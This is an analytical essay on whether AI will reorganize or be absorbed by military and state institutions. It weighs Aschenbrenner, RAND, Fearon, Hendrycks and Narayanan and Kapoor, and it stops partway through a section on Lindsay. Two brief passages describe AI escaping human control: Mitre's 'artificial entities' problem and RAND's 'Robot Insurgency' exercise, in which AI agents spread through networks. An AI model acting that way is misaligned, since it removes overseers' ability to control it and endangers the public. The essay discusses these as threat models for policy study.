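# Whether AI will reorganize national security or be absorbed into existing military institutions

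## What counts as reorganizing and what counts as absorbing

Armed forces, intelligence services and the ministries that fund them are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for work that ranges from drafting memos to steering drones. Defense officials, scholars and AI companies disagree about how this will change the institutions themselves. The disagreement matters because a government that expects upheaval sets up new commands early and moves money away from ships and aircraft, while one that expects gradual uptake spends on training, data and better software for its existing forces.

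On one view, advanced AI will break up the existing order. Cheap autonomous weapons and fast machine planning would turn expensive ships and aircraft, and the commands that run them, into liabilities. New organizations would take over their missions and budgets, and the states or firms that lead in AI would gain power over the rest. Vladimir Putin gave an extreme version in 2017, when he predicted that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

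The other position holds that armed forces will slowly absorb AI into their existing structures, as they did with electricity and computers. Brigades, air wings and fleets would remain, with better software. Military organizations defend their missions and career paths, and a new technology brings benefits only after years of retraining and re-equipping. On this view, AI could matter a great deal without changing how armed forces are organized.

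Two Pentagon projects show the difference between absorbing AI and reorganizing around it. GenAI.mil gives about 3 million civilian and military staff access to frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary of Pentagon policy, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A supply officer who uses it has the same commander, budget and promotion prospects as before. If Congress agrees to create it, the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command for drones would have its own manpower, budget, buying authority and career paths, according to a Pentagon memo quoted in Ryan's *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

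Absorption means that organizations adopt a new technology while keeping their missions, budgets, careers and authority. Reorganization means that the technology either leads to new organizations or ways of fighting that take missions, money or authority from old ones, or changes which states or firms hold power. The distinction does not depend on how useful the technology is. An army that uses a new tool to halve its planning time has still absorbed it if its missions, budgets, careers and authority stay the same.

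### General-purpose technologies

Part of the dispute is about what kind of technology AI is. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) argued that AI is an "enabler" with many uses, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon. Popular discussion often treats it as a weapon. His example was image recognition, which does the same basic task, spotting and tagging objects quickly, in holiday photographs and in video from military drones.

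Economists call a technology of this sort general-purpose. It spreads across most of an economy, keeps improving for a long time, and depends on changes in other technologies before it produces benefits. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies the concept to armed forces, using these three characteristics from the economic literature.

The first criterion is room for continual improvement, on a scale that amounts to a research program of its own. The next is wide use, which means that a general-purpose technology does many different jobs in many industries. Screws are used in nearly every industry, but they don't qualify because they only fasten things. Computers do many different jobs, such as storing records, running simulations and aiming guns.

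The last mark is dependence on complementary changes, meaning changes in training, equipment, procedures and organization that must happen before a technology brings much benefit. The standard example is the factory, which once ran all its machines from a single steam engine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained very little. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, with help from better machine tools and electric storage.

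Submarines and missiles, by contrast, have narrow purposes. An observer can count how many a navy owns and say roughly when it adopted them, which nobody can do for electricity. Aircraft fall in between. They improved for decades, and militaries that changed around them benefited, but Ding and Dafoe do not count them as general-purpose technologies because they have too few uses. Other scholars do, and Ding and Dafoe accept that the boundary is fuzzy. They theorize that general-purpose technologies affect armed forces broadly, late and partly through the civilian economy.

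Calling AI general-purpose does not settle the dispute, because the history of factory electrification supports both sides. Factories first used electric motors to turn their old shafts, which looked like absorption, but later removed the shafts. Early signs of absorption are therefore weak evidence of the eventual outcome. It is no longer too early to judge once an army has retrained its people and rebuilt its procedures around a technology. If the old organizations still hold their missions at that point, the absorption side was right about that army.

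### Revolutions in military affairs

Military thinkers call the far end of the scale a revolution in military affairs, a change in warfare in which new technology, systems, ways of operating and organization combine to make older forces obsolete. The idea grew out of Soviet writing on American precision weapons, and Andrew Marshall, the long-time head of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted it for American use. The defense analyst Andrew Krepinevich set it out in *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest in 1994. He counted as many as ten such revolutions since the fourteenth century and argued that all four kinds of change are necessary.

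His account of artillery shows how the components fit together:

- Technology: Europeans had a recipe for gunpowder by 1267, and cannon appeared on battlefields in significant numbers about sixty years later. For almost another century they changed little.
- Systems: gunmakers then lengthened the barrels, cheaper iron cut the cost of a cannon by about a third, and better powder made each shot stronger.
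- Operations: from the 1420s, besiegers could batter a city into surrender where they had once waited for it to run out of supplies. Defenders had to leave their castles and fight in the open.
- Organization: armies formed permanent siege trains. By 1442 the French crown was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on traditional equipment.

The argument over AI is about the last two components. *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”* (Daniels, 2022) quotes Marshall's view that "the revolution itself takes place only when new concepts of operation develop". Krepinevich's clearest case is 1940, when France and Britain had tanks about equal to Germany's in number and quality but lost to an army with a better concept for using them. He did not count the 1991 Gulf War as a revolution because American forces, though they won quickly, did so without major new organizations or doctrine.

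Krepinevich considers a change revolutionary when militaries recognize, within a fairly short period, that the old measures of strength no longer work. The change itself can be slow. The shift from wooden sailing ships to steel battleships took about fifty years, and the nuclear revolution took about fifteen. A slow spread of AI would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems against the view that AI will reorganize national security.

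In December 2022, Daniels assessed AI against the four components. He found fast but uneven technical progress, some new systems, and little sign of new operations or organization in either the United States or China. Those findings came weeks after ChatGPT's release and now describe a starting point, but his method is still useful. By that method, impressive models and new drones amount to at most half of a revolution if there is no change in how units fight or who commands them.

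The framework has two weaknesses here. Krepinevich required a dramatic rise in military effectiveness, often tenfold or more, which nobody can measure reliably; Ding and Dafoe concede that military output is much harder to measure than economic output. The framework is also of little help in analyzing private companies that keep control of a technology after selling it to an army.

### Adoption-capacity theory

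The four components describe a finished revolution but are less useful for predicting which states will manage one. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) proposed that a state adopts an innovation successfully when it can meet two demands. The first is the financial cost, which depends mostly on the price of each unit and falls when civilians buy the technology too. The second is the organizational change the innovation requires in recruiting, training or operations.

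He tested the theory on four innovations. The ratings below follow the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of his work, and the outcomes follow Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

| Innovation | Cost | Organizational change | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Most states preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles to carriers of their own |
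| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | The gap between major powers and other states widened |
| Battleships | Medium | Medium | Germany gained on Britain, partly because it had no old fleet to replace |
| Suicide terrorism | Low | High | Al-Qaeda took it up; older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

Expensive innovations tend to favor states that are already strong, while cheap ones threaten them. Innovations that require a lot of organizational change give the first state to adopt them a longer lead, because rivals can buy the equipment faster than they can change their organizations. Horowitz expects the most trouble in old organizations that define their job narrowly and have little money for experiments.

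The theory covers new ways of fighting, so Horowitz had to adapt it for AI, which could be used in many of them. In 2018 he expected the US military to adopt Project Maven, its program for analyzing drone video, fairly easily, because Maven threatened no prestigious job. He expected resistance wherever AI required a different mix of forces. His example was the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. The Navy chose not to buy an armed successor and instead bought a refueling drone to support its piloted jets.

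If he is right, absorption is the easy path for a leading military, and also the dangerous one if a rival reorganizes first.

Critics have found problems with the theory. A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies objected that Horowitz never properly defines organizational capacity, which makes it easy to reason in a circle by treating a state's success as proof that it had the capacity. Old organizations might also have lasted because they adapt well. Other critics, in an exchange published by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, argued that size is a better gauge of rigidity than age for terrorist groups. The theory also gives little weight to how badly a state wants something, so it has trouble explaining why North Korea has the bomb. It is more useful for identifying where resistance will arise than for predicting who will win.

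### Five questions for judging a case

Taken together, these ideas suggest five questions to ask of any technology that enters an armed force.

1. Did new bodies gain control of money and people? A new office with an impressive name is poor evidence. Its own staff, its own promotion path and a regular budget line (in the United States, a "program of record") are much better.
2. Did the way of fighting change? Doing the same task faster is a weak yes. A strong yes means that commanders do things they could not do before, or stop doing things that used to work.
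3. Did old organizations lose missions? Governments often add a new body on top of the existing ones and take nothing away from them.
4. Did the ranking of states change? A technology can transform every army at once and leave the strongest where they were.
5. Did control move between the state and private firms? Origin alone proves little. Krepinevich notes that early gunmakers borrowed their casting method from the makers of church bells, and no bell founder told a king where to aim. The question is who can set conditions on use, change the product or withdraw it.

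The answers can differ within one case, as they do for the shift from sail to steel. Warships of 1906 had almost nothing in common with those of 1840, so the way of fighting changed almost completely. Yet the Royal Navy ran the British fleet before and after. France pioneered steam warships and seagoing ironclads, but Britain, which had more money and gave its navy priority, matched and then passed it. Germany gained ground only toward the end. The shift was a revolution if judged by ship design, but absorption if judged by the institution or by Britain's rank for most of the period.

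A single question can also have a split answer, as when control over purchases moves but control over personnel mostly doesn't. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, created a manager for unmanned systems in its memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. On buying drones, the manager outranks everyone but the secretary and the deputy secretary, but has no authority over how forces use drones in operations. Two existing groups became deputy offices under the manager, though their personnel and posts stayed where they were, according to the memo as quoted by Breaking Defense (2026).

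"Reorganized" and "absorbed" are therefore two ends of a scale, and a technology can fall at different points on it for a unit, a military service, a government and the balance between states. The view that AI will reorganize national security is correct only if old organizations lose missions, or power moves between states or toward firms. The view that existing institutions will absorb AI is compatible with large changes in tactics, but not with any of these other changes.

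No single case bears on all five questions, so each counts only toward the questions on which it offers evidence. Electricity had decades to affect both fighting and the ranking of states. GenAI.mil is far too new to have changed that ranking, but we can already see who pays for it and who runs it. A quarrel between an AI company and the Pentagon bears mainly on control.

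## The argument that AI will remake military and state power

People who expect AI to remake military and state power argue that once AI can do most scientific and planning work, it can also do AI research, so each generation of systems would help build the next. Weapons would improve faster too, until a lead of months gave one state a decisive advantage, meaning it could defeat or coerce its rivals without serious risk to itself. Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

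Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended the whole argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which includes the chapter *IV. The Project*. Other writers defend only parts of it.

1. AI comes to do most research and planning. Aschenbrenner expected AI agents to start automating software engineering and other cognitive jobs widely by 2027 or 2028. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. His essay appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.
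2. AI research speeds up AI research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than people would design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion".
3. Years of weapons development shrink into a much shorter time. Aschenbrenner writes of a century of technological progress in a few years, and thinks that the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
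4. A short lead becomes a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of months could settle a war. His comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he credits a lead of twenty to thirty years in military technology with the rout of a very large Iraqi army.
5. Governments reorganize around whoever holds the systems. Aschenbrenner predicted a US government AGI project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter each other from racing ahead by threatening sabotage.

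Each of the first four steps depends on the one before it, so doubt about one weakens those that follow. The fifth could happen even if an earlier step fails, because a government that wrongly believes its rival is close to a decisive advantage may still reorganize or attack.

### AI research that speeds itself up

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why it might not. Automation makes research faster, but the acceleration can fade if each discovery is harder to find than the last.

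Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to train an equally capable system with less computing power. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2, efficiency rose 700-fold by 2026. Today's efficiency affects tomorrow's through two feedback loops. In the first, past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder to find. In the second, which the economists call the core loop, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms.

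They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips only if:

*effect of efficiency on the pace of discovery + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on the pace of discovery) > 1*

In an example with invented numbers, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the pace of discovery by 0.4% directly and by another 0.5% through more capable AI. The total is 0.9%, so efficiency keeps improving but at a falling percentage rate. If the effect through more capable AI rises to 0.7%, the total becomes 1.1% and growth speeds up until something weakens one of these effects, such as a shortage of data, computing power for experiments, or people with good research judgment.

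Cunningham and colleagues compare this condition with data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability. They calculate that each extra point would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15% to meet it. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 15% compounds to a fourfold rise in productivity and 9% to a little more than a doubling.

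On these numbers, AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026. But the paper calls the calculation rough and says there is ample evidence that the 9% is rising. Two of its authors, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a July note for METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. AI labs have recently published more about how their models contribute to research, but outsiders still lack basic facts. The paper asks companies to disclose how fast efficiency is growing inside their labs, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Until companies release these figures, both the 9% and its trend will remain uncertain.

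Other recent work differs mainly in its assumptions about automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation in which growth becomes explosive within six years. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research and automation of 5% of the work in other sectors, so it takes the first step of the argument for granted. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents and computing power to a problem also adds waste and repetition.

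Fast progress alone would not show whether AI will remake military and state power. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI can improve rapidly without self-amplifying feedback, and improvements shared between organizations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single developer is. In that case, acceleration would give any one company or country less of a lead.

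Better AI research also does not lead directly to better weapons. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimizing algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy, and the narrow ones could advance quickly while the broad ones do not. Even well-designed weapons take time to test, build and train with, which limits how much development time faster research can save.

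### Wonder weapons and systemic shifts

In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND set out five problems that AGI would pose for national security. Mitre presented them to a Senate subcommittee the following month. In his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025), he asked the senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model equal to one million programmers, all as capable as the top 1% of human programmers and available on demand. He thought such a model could seriously disrupt the balance between cyber attack and defense.

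The five problems are:

- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly produce a weapon that gives the first state to have it a decisive edge.
- Systemic shifts: AGI might change the sources of national power and so the balance between states.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI might teach people without training how to make dangerous weapons, including malicious software.
- Artificial entities: an AGI might escape human control and act on its own in the world.
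- Instability: the race to build AGI might cause a war, whether or not anyone wins the race.

Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's networks that it could deliver a "splendid first cyber strike", one that leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind. A cyber force has a limited number of experts, so it has to choose which networks they study. A state with a model that could do the work of a million programmers might manage such a strike because it could study nearly all of its rival's networks at once.

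The record of cyberwarfare gives this scenario limited support. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly been tactical and have had less strategic effect than expected. He expects AI to change the conditions that have limited them, some more than others.

In a systemic shift, several militaries would get AGI and adopt it at scale, and the military balance would move toward those that used it best, even without a single spectacular weapon. Mitre mentions the contests between hiding and finding, between precision and mass, and between centralized and decentralized command. If AI made forces much easier to find, for example, a state that had invested in a few large, visible platforms would lose ground to one that had not. He cites Horowitz's book on military diffusion for the view that adopting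 a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first.

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts therefore call for different preparations. A government that fears a wonder weapon has to worry about who trains the first model capable of producing one, because a lead of even a few months could matter. In a systemic shift, a country could develop the technology second and still gain the most by changing its forces sooner. People who expect systemic shifts largely agree with the absorption side that organizations change slowly, but they expect that slow change to alter how states rank in power.

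A similar question is whether an early economic lead from AI would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes early leads that fade from those that reinforce themselves, and says that AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that would let the leader lock in its position. It is less clear how much a richer economy would help in war.

### Nuclear retaliation as a limit on any lead

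In the same RAND collection as Brundage, the political scientist James Fearon thinks neither wonder weapons nor systemic shifts are likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preemptive attack. He argues that AGI would not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has about 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. America's far larger forces have not given it any noticeable ability to coerce the Kim regime. If wealth and better weapons can't overcome a small nuclear arsenal now, even very rapid growth from AGI would not let one great power conquer another.

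A state could escape nuclear retaliation only by destroying all its enemy's nuclear weapons first or stopping all of them from arriving. In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work together in an operation that nobody can rehearse against the real target. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. The defender also has simple countermeasures, such as decoys, control systems with no outside connection, or attack plans that a general chooses by flipping a coin. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior.

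Perfect missile defense looks no easier, because a state could deliver a bomb without a missile, by smuggling a small one into the enemy's country or sending it to a port by underwater drone. According to Fearon, only something like near-universal mind control could guarantee success against such methods.

He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation. AGI might make one side stronger without making it care more about what is at stake.

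Fearon's argument is convincing about conquest, but it does not rule out smaller victories. He concedes that AI could help a state defeat a non-nuclear opponent, or take territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. He mentions that AI might improve targeting in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. A state that could find all its enemy's cyber intrusions while disabling the enemy's command networks would gain a great deal, at least for a time, though he does not know whether that is realistic. His countermeasures also take time, and a race to restore the nuclear balance would itself be dangerous. So a decisive advantage over the United States, China or Russia looks unlikely, but limited wars and pressure on countries without nuclear weapons could still change the ranking of states.

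Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups who could use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons, or to spread distrust within a society. He suspects that the largest military gain would go to the state that used AGI to make its arms industry far more productive. To do that, its government would have to settle conflicts between agencies, firms and regions, and its ability to settle them would depend more on the government itself than on the AI.

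### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project includes dates, unlike most claims about AGI and the state. He expected alarm to spread through Washington around 2026 or 2027, after demonstrations that AI could, for example, help novices make bioweapons or autonomously hack critical systems. "The Project" would be under way by some time between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, the labs would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power.

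This need not mean nationalization. The labs might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the large cloud companies. He expects the state to take charge because of superintelligence, by which he means AI much smarter than humans. (Since September 2026, the US executive branch has used "super intelligence" for AI of any kind.) He argues that no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that commercial competition would push the labs to ignore warning signs. He also argues that officials would not leave what he considers the most powerful military weapon under the command of a chief executive.

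By October 2026 the leading American labs had not merged. The Pentagon had become a large user of frontier models through GenAI.mil, but private companies still controlled their development. Mitre told the Senate in 2025 that the technology is "not being developed by government". In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues were still asking companies for basic facts about their research.

This does not refute a forecast that runs to 2028, especially as Aschenbrenner expected the government to be late and clumsy. In his main precedent, the Manhattan Project, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, and the government responded by forming a committee. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. American officials at first ignored a British finding in 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort began only that December. A slow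 start is therefore consistent with his forecast but doesn't support it, since most technologies that governments neglect never get a Manhattan Project.

### The nuclear analogy

After 1945 the United States reorganized across its government around one technology, nuclear weapons. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the laboratories and bomb production from the Army. Strategic Air Command, also founded that year, became the main force for delivering the bombs. The National Security Act of 1947 made the Air Force independent of the Army and created the National Security Council and the Central Intelligence Agency, although much of that law responded to other lessons of the war. By the mid-1950s the Air Force had the largest share of the defense budget. International institutions took longer, with the International Atomic Energy Agency founded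 in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology that remade state power. New organizations got money and people, the Army lost missions, and two superpowers pulled ahead of all other states. But much of the older military survived, including infantry divisions and fleets, which fits Horowitz's rating of nuclear weapons as expensive but requiring little change from existing organizations.

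Governments built the first nuclear weapons in secret and allowed civilian uses later, whereas companies developed AI models and sold them to the public before most soldiers had used one. Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and that Boeing built bombers for the military before it used the same technology in the 707 airliner. But in both examples, the state was in charge or was the main customer from the beginning. To gain the same position in AI, a government would have to take control of a large industry with customers around the world.

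The bomb also has a narrow purpose, and inspectors can look for the few facilities that produce its material. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in Kreps and colleagues, point out that the civilian and military uses of AI are often identical. To verify a limit on military AI, inspectors would need access so deep that they would learn a country's military and commercial secrets. The two call this a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognizable, for instance with distinct hardware or watermarks.

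Brundage is somewhat more hopeful. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and each chip can do only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could try to account for most of a country's computing power. He concedes that outside signs alone probably wouldn't reveal whether a data center is doing civilian or military work. His proposal could cover frontier systems but not the many smaller ones that armies also use.

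### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a counterpart to nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the effort, first through spying and covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, by striking its data centers. Each state would know this and hold back. The paper argues that this standoff already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers, and that governments should make it more stable.

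RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a prisoner's dilemma that shows why the United States and China might sabotage each other. Growth would be highest if both cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both do. In another RAND model, the incentives favor faster development until states create ways to coordinate. These results depend on the payoffs the models assume, and leaders may see the payoffs differently.

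Karl Mueller of RAND gives several reasons to doubt that countries would sabotage a rival's effort to build AGI. China might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, then steal or copy their work and put it to use faster, in which case sabotage would harm its own plans. Outsiders would also struggle to tell how close a lab is to AGI, so it would be hard to know when a rival had crossed the line that should trigger an attack.

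Threats of retaliation work best when the victim knows whom to punish. A missile strike on a data center would be obvious, but an attacker might be able to hide its role in a cyberattack, an assassination or covert sabotage of equipment. Some of these methods are also cheap, so an attacker might try them even with poor odds of success. Nuclear deterrence had fewer of these problems, because everyone could recognize a destroyed city and few states could have destroyed one.

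Mueller expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s, and he expects armies and economies to need more than a few years after that to integrate it widely. He thinks the risk of war depends less on the actual timetable than on what leaders believe about it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, who has similar concerns, argues that the main danger is a long, murky period before AGI, and that faster and more open development might reduce it. Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends largely on whether states in a hurry would be open, and Brundage's examples of commercial competition give some reason to doubt that they would.

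A more recent proposal relies less on threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks and limit disruption. They take the idea from changes that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Similarly, Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should subtract the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption when they count their gains from AI. Building resilience is sensible if an early lead usually fades, but it would help much less if the first state to reach AGI could dominate the rest.

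### How officials responded in RAND's exercises

RAND has run "Day After AGI" exercises to study how a government would act in such a crisis. In a typical one, ten to sixteen people play senior members of the National Security Council for two hours. They discuss news of a crisis, receive an update, and recommend a course to the president. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which an AI-generated virus is accidentally released.

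*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of "Two Moonshots", the scenario closest to Aschenbrenner's forecast. Participants first learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then an American company claimed to have already reached AGI and asked for government support. Participants often favored more investment and looser energy rules, and some considered giving the labs access to classified data.

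Participants disagreed over whether the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted aggressive measures that would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those more worried about AI safety would have given up some of the lead over China to reach an understanding with it. Neither group could check the company's claim, so both wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a lead was real and would last. People with the same information recommended nearly opposite policies, which supports Mueller's emphasis on belief.

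Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a game in which a massive cyberattack hits the United States and nobody can say who is responsible. About a week later in the scenario, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that have escaped human control and are spreading through the world's networks. Participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. They believed the country had no plan for finding and shutting down infected systems, and many pointed out that most of the people who could analyze the agents worked for private companies.

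The exercises are weak evidence about what a real government would do. RAND runs them to help officials prepare, not to predict events, and the designers build a grave AI crisis into the scenario from the start. But the results suggest what kind of reorganization officials might choose. In both scenarios, participants looked for ways to work with AI companies, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's Boeing-style contracts than to a new Manhattan Project.

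Such partnerships could give the companies a good deal of power. In the European exercises that Shamir, van Soest and colleagues describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), governments had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share during the crisis. The researchers suggest that governments use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information.

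## The argument that existing institutions will absorb AI

The best-known defenders of the absorption argument say it would hold even if models improved very fast. They argue that a better model changes an institution only after developers have built a usable product from it, people have learned to work with that product, and the institution has changed its rules and routines. Those later steps can go only as fast as testing, training and budgeting allow.

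### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their definition of "normal" includes transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades. They consider the usual definition of "superintelligence" incoherent.

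Narayanan and Kapoor separate several steps that discussions of AI progress often combine. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion spreads those products through society as people and firms decide to adopt them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) further divides diffusion into the time people need to learn a tool and the changes in organizations and laws that may have to follow. The military examples in this table are illustrations, since Narayanan and Kapoor give none.

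| Stage | What slows it | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas | A better method for recognizing objects in images |
| Innovation | Testing in the real world; knowledge that nobody has written down | Software that tags vehicles in drone video |
| Early adoption | Habits, training, fear of errors | Analysts learn when to trust the tags |
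| Adaptation | Rules, budgets, the need for many people to change together | An intelligence staff redesigns its jobs around the software |

The pace of invention matters least to their argument. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They see reasons why new methods may come slowly, but say AI's effects would be gradual even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. If they are right, whether AI research speeds itself up matters much less to armed forces than Aschenbrenner supposes.

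Most of their evidence concerns the later stages. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving supplies data for better software. Their progress took more than two decades because each round put cars on roads with people, so developers could expand only as far as safety allowed. A weapon that has to tell soldiers from civilians is more like a self-driving car than like AlphaZero.

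Availability is also a poor measure of adoption. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Use may well have grown in the two years since. Similarly, 3 million people have access to GenAI.mil, but that figure does not measure how much of their work they now do differently.

In high-stakes work, a tool can also look ready when it isn't. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so in the tests the program was partly relying on doctors' own suspicions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to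 keep adoption slow wherever errors could do serious harm.

Their main precedent for changes to whole organizations is factory electrification, whose productivity gains took nearly forty years to appear after Edison's first central power station. The guide adds the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from not replacing it has become obvious.

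Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics". They think nuclear power, which never set off an arms race, is the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI, but they leave open whether military AI should be compared to nuclear weapons. Using their essay to predict what will happen to armies therefore extends their argument. This is easy to defend for payroll, maintenance and recruiting, which look much like civilian office work, but harder for combat.

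### How their view has changed

In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that self-improving AI would not get around the limits they describe, because many of those limits lie outside AI systems. For example, a model that redesigns itself still can't make a ministry rewrite its rules. They also admitted that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he thought its dangers abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that their arguments about jobs and misuse rest on different grounds. They argue that the economic effects will be slow because AI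 spreads slowly. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption".

They still oppose extraordinary measures and prefer to invest in stronger defenses, but they concede that AI might upset the balance in cyberspace and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. A small cyber unit may need little more organizational change to adopt AI than a criminal gang does, so a government can rely on slow adoption less against hacking than against tank brigades.

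By July 2026 Narayanan had also attached a condition to the framework. In a keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he called it correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He did not predict one, and he argued that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In another 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he still spoke of change taking decades. The condition does not change his forecast, but it gives his critics a clearer way to prove him wrong.

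### Orderly data and agreed goals

The political scientist Jon Lindsay makes an argument about war itself. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, written after ChatGPT's release, he argues that commercial AI works well because the institutions around it provide what it needs. An online retailer, for example, records millions of similar purchases and can try a recommendation and see at once whether the customer buys. Courts enforce its contracts, and everyone in the company agrees that a sale is good.

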